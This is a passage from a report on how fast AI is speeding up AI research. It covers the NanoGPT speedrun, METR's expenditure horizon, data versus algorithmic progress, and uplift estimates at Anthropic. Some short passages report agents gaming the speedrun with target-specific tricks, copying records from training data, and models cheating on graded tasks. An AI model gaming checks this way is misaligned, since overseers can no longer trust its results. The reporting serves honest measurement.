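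Some work also has to happen in order. If a project takes ten weeks, and four of those go to experiments that each depend on the last, doubling the staff can at best halve the other six weeks. The project then takes at least seven weeks, not five. The Jones equation represents all of these losses with the exponent λ.

Better methods of dividing up research can reduce these losses, so Trammell's growth model allows for such methods. For example, an accurate simulator of a factory's production line would let engineers test many changes at once. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, let the project use more compute effectively at one time. In the ten-week project, a tool that cut the sequential experiments from four weeks to one would let the doubled staff finish in four weeks, which would be impossible through hiring alone.

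Trammell thinks such methods have usually improved fast enough that progress was limited more by the supply of researchers, though automation could reverse this. Finding better ways to organise researchers is also research, and it faces the same limits.

Copies of one AI model may be easier to coordinate than people, but they tend to have the same ideas. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model generate 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics, and only about 200 per topic were distinct. Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to make teams of AI systems more diverse than human teams, because they can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain.

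### Research taste as a hit rate

A simple way to put a number on research taste is to take the share of tested ideas that work:

improvements found = ideas tested × hit rate

A laboratory with a hit rate of 3% has to test 200 ideas to find six improvements, while one with a hit rate of 6% has to test only 100. If every test uses the same amount of compute, doubling the hit rate yields as many improvements as doubling experimental compute, which makes good judgement especially valuable to a laboratory that is short of chips. But a hit rate cannot exceed 100%, so perfect judgement would multiply a hit rate of 3% by about 33 and a hit rate of 25% by only four.

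Hit rates can be very low in practice. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, in which an AI agent repeatedly edited and tested the training code of a small language model. In about two days the agent tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, a hit rate of just under 3%. A contributor to the speedrun told METR that of roughly 30 ideas tried over three days at Christmas, one worked.

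But the agent's 20 changes together improved training time by about 11%, or roughly half a percent each, while the contributor's one success, a new form of attention, improved it by 3.1%. The two were working on different programs, and the comparison favours the human because METR asked only about successful records. Still, it shows that a hit rate doesn't measure the size of the gains, so researchers can raise theirs by testing only safe, minor changes, without having better taste.

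The two contributors METR interviewed said they mostly worked on ideas that failed. Each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This is more plausible for a model that trains in under two minutes than for a frontier model. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, that coding agents help its researchers run more experiments, while people still judge which ideas to pursue. If the additional ideas are worse than the ones researchers would have tested anyway, the number of improvements will rise less than the number of experiments.

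### Judging ideas before testing them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto tested whether a language model could propose good research ideas. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, of whom 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed both the human and the model's ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel (about 5.6 out of 10, compared with 4.8 for the human ideas) but slightly less feasible.

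These ratings were of proposals that nobody had yet carried out. In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the same team randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. Other researchers then reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

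The follow-up covered 43 projects and used a model from 2024, so it can't show whose ideas would be better now. But it suggests that experts' first impressions are an unreliable measure of research taste, even in their own field.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this kind of judgement more directly in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, also from 2025. They asked people and models which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas in natural language processing, human experts were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained for the task and that could search for papers was right 64.4% of the time. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, it was right 77% of the time, while standard models did no better than chance.

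The trained system picked the better of two unpublished ideas 63.6% of the time. If a laboratory had 100 such pairs and could test only one idea from each, it would test the better idea about 64 times by following the system, compared with about 50 by choosing at random. This would save a useful amount of compute, though the system would still pick the worse idea about 36 times. Experts may judge ideas better inside their own laboratory, where they know the code and have seen earlier experiments fail.

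### The speedrun as a record of ideas

The NanoGPT speedrun publicly documents successive improvements to one piece of AI research. METR sorted the speedrun's first 77 records by where the idea came from. Techniques imported from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work contributed a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest contributed a further factor of 1.6. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31x. The optimizer Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but about a third of the later records were inventions.

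In its later study, METR estimated how much human work went into each improvement. The two contributors reported spending 142 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8% faster. For all the records, METR had an AI model estimate the hours from the code changes and related discussion, then multiplied the estimates by 1.58 because they had been too low for those six. At $150 an hour, each 1% improvement cost about $200 in the contest's early months and has cost about $2,500 since January 2025.

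Much of this apparent twelvefold fall in the returns to research may reflect a shift from borrowing techniques to inventing them. The early contributors mostly borrowed techniques that others had already developed, and METR estimates that inventing a technique took about eight times as much work per 1% improvement as borrowing one.

More surprisingly, the cost has stayed about the same since then, even though training time fell by another 57%. In the Jones equation, this would put β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, near zero, but METR doubts that β would stay there over a wider range. The contributors said that their tools and intuition had improved while the remaining good ideas had become scarcer, so the cost may have stayed steady because these two trends happened to cancel out.

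The estimates of hours are also weak. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours of work, while the AI model estimated about 7. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That adds 28 hours to each of that person's 18 records, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. METR's total leaves out this background work, and the public record does not include people who tried and never set a record.

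### A model in which easy improvements go first

Cunningham and Shetty offer a model of what happens when AI agents join such a search. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly and can reach all of them. If f is the fraction of apples within the robot's reach, then

share remaining = f × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − f) × e^(−r_H x_H)

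Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements per dollar. Both kinds of spending reduce the first term, but only spending on people reduces the second.

Suppose that agents can reach 30% of the improvements and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. If r_H is 0.1 per $1,000 and r_A is 1, the model gives these results:

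| Spending | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $3,000 | 29% | 26% |
| $4,000 | 29% | 33% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The agents at first find more improvements than people for the same spending, but people overtake them at about $3,400. A laboratory that can use both should switch to people after spending $1,350 on agents, because the next dollar then yields more if spent on people, although the agents are still ahead in total. By that point the agents have found 22% of the improvements. Finding these with people alone would have cost about $2,500, so the laboratory has saved a little under $1,200.

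After the switch, people remove the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar as they would have without the agents. Each generation of agents in this model therefore gives progress a one-time push, whereas in most models of automated research better AI makes progress permanently faster. Running the same agents again achieves little, because they have already picked the apples they can reach. If better agents are released often, the pushes could still look like smooth, rapid growth.

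Cunningham and Shetty extend the model to agents that work on AI research itself, where each improvement lets the next generation of agents make harder ones. Progress is self-sustaining only if there are enough improvements that are slightly too hard for the current agents. An acceleration could start in a part of AI research with many easy improvements and stop where the next ones need much deeper ideas.

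The sharp boundary between what agents can and can't reach is a simplification. The model also leaves out people working with agents and the way one discovery can make others easier to find. In practice, a new idea from a person often makes possible smaller improvements that an agent can make.

There is some evidence that agents find the easier improvements. In one benchmark that Cunningham and Shetty cite, an agent made a program 142 times as fast by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard mathematics library. The speedrun's four records credited partly to AI systems were also fairly shallow, but METR notes that they were much like a random sample of recent human records. One of the systems found a bug that people had missed for months, which made the training program ignore a setting without warning.

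### The expenditure horizon

In the example above, agents and people make equal progress on the same problem when each has a budget of about $3,400. METR calls this budget the expenditure horizon. It resembles METR's time horizon, but it is based on the size of each improvement rather than on success or failure, and it includes the cost of experiments.

METR measured this horizon by giving six models up to $10,000 each to improve on the speedrun's March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 chips, and in most runs the agents spent 70 to 90% of their money on experiments. When METR timed the results again, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

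Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300. At the assumed wage, that is about 22 hours of human work, less than the "about 1 week" that Cunningham and Shetty had suggested for agents in March 2026, and far less than the "around a month" elsewhere in the same article. The $3,300 is about 1.3% of the $250,000 worth of labour that METR estimates people had put into the contest.

The horizon depends heavily on how much people's work costs. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1% improvement, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. Wasteful experiments affect the horizon less. The agents' gains had nearly levelled off, so cheaper experiments would mostly let the agents reach the same plateau sooner.

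The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept, but these accounted for only 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. The other ideas included tricks that depended on the exact loss target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it would be less useful than human contributions for other models. This suggests that the expenditure horizon may overstate what the agents add to AI research in general.

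The starting point also matters. When METR started agents from a record set in November 2024, some of them copied later records from their training data. Starting from the March 2026 record avoided this problem, but that record already included improvements found by AI systems, which would leave fewer easy ones for the agents to find.

Newer models have gone much further on a related task. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs on a version of the contest limited to the optimizer. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting program and the human record, compared with 39.4% for Opus 4.8 and 8.1% for GPT-5.5. Approaching a human record is easier than beating it, and some models may have known parts of the human solution. But Fable 5 had closed only about 41% of the gap after 24 hours and reached its final result in a run of 8.7 days, so it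 kept finding improvements well after the first day. If an agent's returns no longer fall faster than people's, the two curves may never cross, and the expenditure horizon is then undefined. METR suggests that in this case researchers should measure agents as they measure people, by the cost of each further 1% improvement.

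## How much of the progress comes from data?

The NanoGPT speedrun fixes the training text, so contestants can improve only the program. Laboratories can also change their training data. Forecasters usually count the compute saved by better data as algorithmic progress, even if nobody has improved an algorithm. The distinction between data and algorithms matters for a forecast because good text can run out, and laboratories have to keep paying for other kinds of data.

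### What models learn from

Pretraining text comes mostly from the web. GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and an open copy of that collection holds about 9 billion tokens. Newer collections start from scrapes of the whole web, and some of their makers train a classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

Laboratories also pay professionals to write examples. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese article from 凤凰网, describes a project at the data company Mercor. Several hundred people wrote questions that chatbot users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours.

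Synthetic data is text written by a model. Models tend to repeat themselves. In a quick test by Leandro von Werra, reported in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, three of the four stories Claude wrote about a historic event were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. Developers get more varied and accurate text by giving the model a source to work from, such as a Wikipedia article, and by discarding output that fails a check.

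For reinforcement learning, developers need tasks that a program can grade. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at laboratories and their suppliers, give a replica of the Airbnb website as an example. The model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and the grader checks its answer.

### Millidge's argument and a test of it

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data. The main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008,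 but benchmarks don't test that. Part of the measured gain therefore comes from training models on material closer to the tests.

Qwen3's training data was also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge admits to offering no detailed evidence and proposes training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

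For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel's team took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while replacing the older recipe with the newer one helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

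The gains from the new text (12x) and the new recipe (3.7x) overlap. Multiplied together they would come to 44x, but changing both at once raised efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. If we credit the text with its full 12x, the recipe adds only 1.25x. If we credit the recipe with its full 3.7x, the text adds about 4x. Data therefore accounts for between about half and nine-tenths of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

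The 12x is close to Byrnes's guess of 8x from better data and Gundlach's estimate of about 10x, both from the earlier discussion of GPT-2. All three figures concern small models, and larger ones may gain less. Patel suggests that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can absorb mediocre text too. Many recipe improvements also matter mainly at large scale, because they keep huge training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

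The choice of benchmarks matters as well. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than the 2019 web text, probably because the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Coding benchmarks might have favoured a different collection.

### Better data or better use of data?

The statistical evidence supports two nearly opposite interpretations. In the 2024 study behind the standard estimate of 3x a year, most of the progress appeared as growth in effective data, not effective parameters. Ho, who led the study, calls this consistent with Millidge's view. But effective data grows in the same way whether each token becomes more useful or algorithms learn more from each token. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same study to argue that data will not become a bottleneck, because better algorithms can learn more from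 existing text.

A forecaster can't tell from the fitted equation which of these readings is right. Ho also considers the split weak evidence, because the confidence intervals were very wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

Byrnes expects better data to improve benchmark scores and practical usefulness, but probably not perplexity. The standard 3x estimate is based on perplexity, so Millidge's argument applies more strongly to estimates from benchmarks, which are usually higher. Algorithms have also improved, since training in the speedrun became 31 times as fast on fixed text. Data probably accounts for most of the benchmark gains of small models, but nobody has published a comparable experiment on frontier models.

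### When public text runs short

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla et al., 2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gave an 80% chance that developers would fully use this stock between 2026 and 2032. Writers were still relying on this estimate in 2026.

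The earlier estimate of the stock of high-quality text was about 10 trillion tokens. It rose fivefold after researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and papers, and another two- to fivefold after they found that models could be trained on the same text several times with little harm. Yet the date when text was expected to run out moved only from 2024 to 2028, because demand was growing so fast. According to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, from April 2024, training datasets were tripling every year while the data on the internet grew by about 7%. At that rate, ten times as much text would last only about two years longer.

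Developers can use up the text sooner by training a smaller model on more of it, which makes the finished model cheaper to run. This is called overtraining. Training compute is roughly 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and the most efficient use of training compute is about 20 tokens per parameter. If a developer uses k times that many tokens per parameter, a stock of D tokens runs out when

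training compute ≈ 6 × D × D / (20 × k)

Training on the full stock of 300 trillion tokens without overtraining would take about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues calculated a similar figure, 5 × 10^28, and expected developers to reach it in 2028. With tenfold overtraining, developers would use up the text at a tenth of the compute. Villalobos and colleagues projected that this would happen by 2027 with fivefold overtraining and by 2025 with hundredfold overtraining. Llama 3 70B was overtrained about tenfold, and Patel says some frontier models are overtrained as much as a hundredfold.

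Those projections imply that some developers have already reached the limit. But the projections assume that training runs keep growing, and GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't tell how much usable text developers have left.

Progress would continue after the training text ran out. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers could train larger models on the same text and gain the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute before the benefit levelled off.

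### Gains that end and gains that can continue

Developers can gain from filtering a fixed stock of text only once. Suppose a laboratory has 100 trillion tokens of web text and a training run needs 40 trillion. If the laboratory keeps only the best tenth, it must train on the remaining text four times, and if it keeps only the best hundredth, 40 times. Patel notes that dozens of repetitions give worse results than a larger, less carefully filtered collection.

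Progress could slow considerably once the gains from better data run out. In Patel's experiment, efficiency grew 1.57x a year from better data and recipes together, but only 1.24x from better recipes alone. Over three years, those rates compound to 3.9x and 1.9x. Automated researchers might find the remaining data gains faster, since they can test a filter by training small models on the text it selects, but they would also reach the limit sooner.

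Synthetic text might enlarge the stock of training data. Tramel (2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi models went from about 7 billion synthetic tokens in 2023 to about 400 billion in 2024, still far short of the roughly 10 trillion that frontier models need. In one study that Tramel cites, rephrased web pages did no harm, but synthetic textbooks made models worse when they formed a large share of the training text. Synthetic data from a stronger model can save a lot of compute. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an older model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. Like other gains from distillation, this is better evidence about catching up with existing models than about advancing the frontier.

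Cunningham and colleagues think that suppliers could produce more reinforcement learning tasks as demand grows, and that AI systems could help. A model learns by comparing better and worse attempts at a task, so it learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always solves. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. As models improve, laboratories therefore need a continuing supply of harder tasks, and interviewees said that the main difficulty was maintaining quality while producing more.

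A forecaster should assume that gains from filtering data will shrink over time, and that gains from new training tasks will depend on how fast laboratories and their suppliers can produce good ones. Millidge is pessimistic about new tasks because covering every human skill this way would be slow and enormously expensive. Ho thinks gains from better data might depend less on compute than gains from algorithms do, in which case automated researchers could speed up progress by building better training tasks.

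### What laboratories spend on data

Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of what laboratories spend on data, but suppliers' revenues give some idea. In 2025, Millidge put the revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at about $1 billion each. Mercor, another supplier, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. These Mercor figures come from a report by The Information, summarised in Chinese in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026). Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offer lawyers as much as $400 an hour for such work.

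The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models attempt tasks. A billion dollars is about a quarter of Anthropic's estimated spending on research compute in 2025, but only about 2.5% of its annualised spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI estimates at close to $40 billion.

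Spending on data may understate how much it matters. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 of compute on each task. The lab uses the task five times, and each use costs $480 for 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens. A bad task could waste all of that compute. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has an interest in this argument, but the calculation shows how a small data budget can limit what a much larger compute budget achieves.

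### Why automatic checking matters

A program can grade thousands of attempts at a coding problem by running tests, and it can grade attempts at many mathematics problems by checking the final answer. Developers can use the same checks to filter synthetic data. A financial analysis or an advertisement has no such test, so an expert has to judge it or write criteria for a model to apply.

Another reason for the rapid progress in coding, according to Von Werra, is that programmers have left an unusually rich record of their work. Public code collections contain 28 million projects, along with their revision histories and discussions of what went wrong. Code is also easy to check, so it is hard to tell which advantage mattered more. AI should improve faster in other professions with better graders if checking was decisive, but more slowly in professions that don't document how they work if the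 record was. Both are problems in science, because papers usually leave out failed attempts and checking a claim may require a new experiment.

Automatic graders also make mistakes. A program can pass every test and still be badly designed, and models sometimes cheat by finding the solution online. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered resistance to cheating the most important quality of a task. Demand for tasks is nevertheless spreading to office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

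Benchmarks cover some occupations far better than others. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found benchmarks for 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. Mercor sells evaluations and counted only 29 benchmarks, so actual coverage may be better. Still, benchmarks mostly measure progress on work that someone has found a way to grade.

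Applying a rate measured in coding to other work is risky. Suppose the time horizon for some other kind of work is 64 times shorter than for coding, which is six doublings. It will reach coding's current level in three and a half years if it doubles every seven months, but if it doubles every 14 months, it will take seven years, and coding will have moved even further ahead. A forecaster needs measurements of the other work at several dates to know which rate applies.

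The same problem arises within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making inference cheaper, which is easy to verify, than with designing new architectures.

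## How much are AI systems already speeding up AI research?

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research in 2026 vary from about 1.4x to 8x, mainly because they measure different things. Surveys measure how much faster people feel they work, counts of code measure one product of that work, and controlled trials measure how long people take on real tasks. The rate at which a whole laboratory's models improve is the measure closest to research output, but it is also the hardest to attribute to AI.

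### What technical staff report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work. Their answers suggest an uplift of roughly 1.4x to 2x. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment written before Claude Mythos Preview was announced, similarly estimates an uplift in research engineering of about 1.4x at the start of 2026, rising to 1.6x at OpenAI and Anthropic. It attributes the rise to better models and tools, but also to people moving towards work where AI helps most.

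Anthropic's staff reported a much higher uplift. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on the company's research teams. Respondents compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway, and the median answer was about 4x. Favaro and Clark expect that the true uplift was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and developers have overestimated AI's help before.

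According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal 4x would mean that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The essay describes an uplift that large as very unlikely. Respondents may have been thinking mainly of the tasks they give to Claude.

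Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used an earlier staff survey to help argue that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing reply as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence.

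### Code merged per engineer

Records of merged code don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic reports that the amount of code each of its engineers merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. By the second quarter of 2026, it was 8 times the 2024 level. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

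Favaro and Clark call the 8x "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the extra code is work nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had not thought them worth four years of an engineer's time, so counting them as four years of uplift would overstate the gain.

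Code quality is another difficulty. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing code changes that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Many, but not all, of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

OpenAI reports that coding models' share of its research compute grew 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. This growth shows how quickly OpenAI's researchers adopted the models, but not how much research that compute produced.

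### Why a faster task speeds up the whole job less

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 20 of them coding. If AI makes coding four times as fast, the same work takes 5 + 20 = 25 hours, so the researcher is 1.6 times as fast. If coding becomes instant, the other 20 hours remain, and the researcher is only twice as fast. In general, if coding takes a fraction c of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

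speedup of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − c) + c / s)

AI can be far better than people at one part of research and still have a modest effect on the total, because the overall speedup is limited by the share of time that part takes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3x speedup in May 2025 and Mythos Preview about 52x in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. But if this kind of work takes up 5% of a researcher's week, doing it instantly makes the researcher only about 5% faster.

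The same thing happens again when we move from one researcher to a whole laboratory, because research also needs compute. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR cites an approximate formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

research pace = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute held fixed, the formula converts researchers' uplift as follows:

| Uplift for each researcher | Pace of the laboratory's research |
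|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.5x |
| 2.8x | 1.8x |
| 3.5x | 2x |
| 4x | 2.1x |

Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling the pace of the company's progress. That is compatible with an uplift of 2x or more for each researcher, but not with a literal 4x uplift, unless compute matters even more than the formula assumes.

### Kwa's analysis of the eightfold rise in code

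Kwa tried to infer the researchers' uplift from the 8x increase in code output. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and code and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas form, where each can partly replace the other. If code output rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This is more than the twofold limit in the example of the 40-hour week, which assumed that every project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work. Under that assumption, even instant coding would only let the researcher finish twice as many projects and write twice as much code, not eight times as much. So if the lines are worth as much as before, researchers must have changed the mix, for example by choosing projects that need more code.

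We don't know how easily code can replace other work, but Kwa found that this hardly affects the answer. Let s be the speedup in coding and σ the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, then for any σ other than 1

uplift = (0.5 × s^(σ − 1) + 0.5)^(1 / (σ − 1))

code output = s^σ × uplift^(1 − σ)

Setting code output to 8 and solving for s gives:

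| σ | Speedup in coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher's uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.7x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend the time they save on that other work, so coding must have become extremely fast to yield eight times the code. When it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel. Anthropic could narrow the range of σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, by reporting how much time its researchers now spend on code.

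The estimate is much more sensitive to what a line of code is worth. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's rough central value of 1.83 reduces the 8x to 4.4x and the uplift to 2.1x. Nate Rush, also at METR, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6x.

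Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent rise. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. If wordiness explained that rise, Claude's code would have had to become far wordier within six months. The argument is weaker against the possibility that much of the added code has little value, because people produce more low-value code as coding gets easier. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree. An uplift between 1.5x and 3x fits the code data and is also consistent with moderate exaggeration by Anthropic's staff.

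### Controlled trials

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. METR ran one in 2025, randomly deciding for each task whether experienced open-source developers could use AI. The developers took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used models from early 2025, so it doesn't measure how useful current ones are. It remains the best evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds up their own work or slows it down.

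METR had trouble running a second trial with newer tools. Its *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* explains that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several agents at once, so METR could not tell how long any one task had taken.

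The refusals probably made AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI halves the working time of 50 out of 100 developers and does nothing for the rest. The average saving is 25% if everyone takes part, but only about 8% among those who remain if 40 of the 50 who benefit refuse. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed developers up, but METR did not trust the trial to show by how much.

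METR has since tried using 5,305 records of its staff's work with Claude Code to put an upper bound on the gain. An advantage of this method is that nobody has to give up AI. But the records can't show what people would have done without AI, and if someone would never have attempted a task by hand, AI hasn't saved them the time it would have taken.

Trials of single coding tasks would also not show how much faster the laboratory as a whole is progressing. To measure that, METR needed data from inside a company.

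### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's eleven-week study of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees between August 12 and October 29, 2026, and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

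METR's access included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try these models itself, and dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it. This matters for measuring the pace of research because a model can help with research for months before its public release, and some models are never released.

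METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from other developers gave 1.4x. METR suggested that this lower figure might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, and that 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising.

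METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times its old level, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace.

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI assistance speeds up research but does not directly give the laboratory more chips. Research must therefore more than double in speed for capability growth to double. Suppose that half of the old pace came from growth in training compute, which continued as before, and half from research. For capability growth to reach 1.9 times its old pace, research must have become 2.8 times as fast. Without AI's share of the gain, research would have been about 1.4 times as fast, so AI roughly doubled its speed. Greenblatt's formula then implies an uplift of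 about 3.7x for each researcher.

Repeating the calculation with 1.4x, the figure that includes other developers, gives an uplift of about 2.2x. The two results fall on either side of Kwa's 2.5x, and the higher one is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. This is only a rough check, since it relies on METR's guess of 80% and assumes an even split between compute and research. But it does mean that if capability growth has doubled because of AI, an uplift of 1.4x for each researcher is too low to explain it.

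### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

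METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it, so it may not be decisive. The redactions matter particularly for judging whether AI research will keep accelerating. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year, but outsiders have to take this largely on trust.

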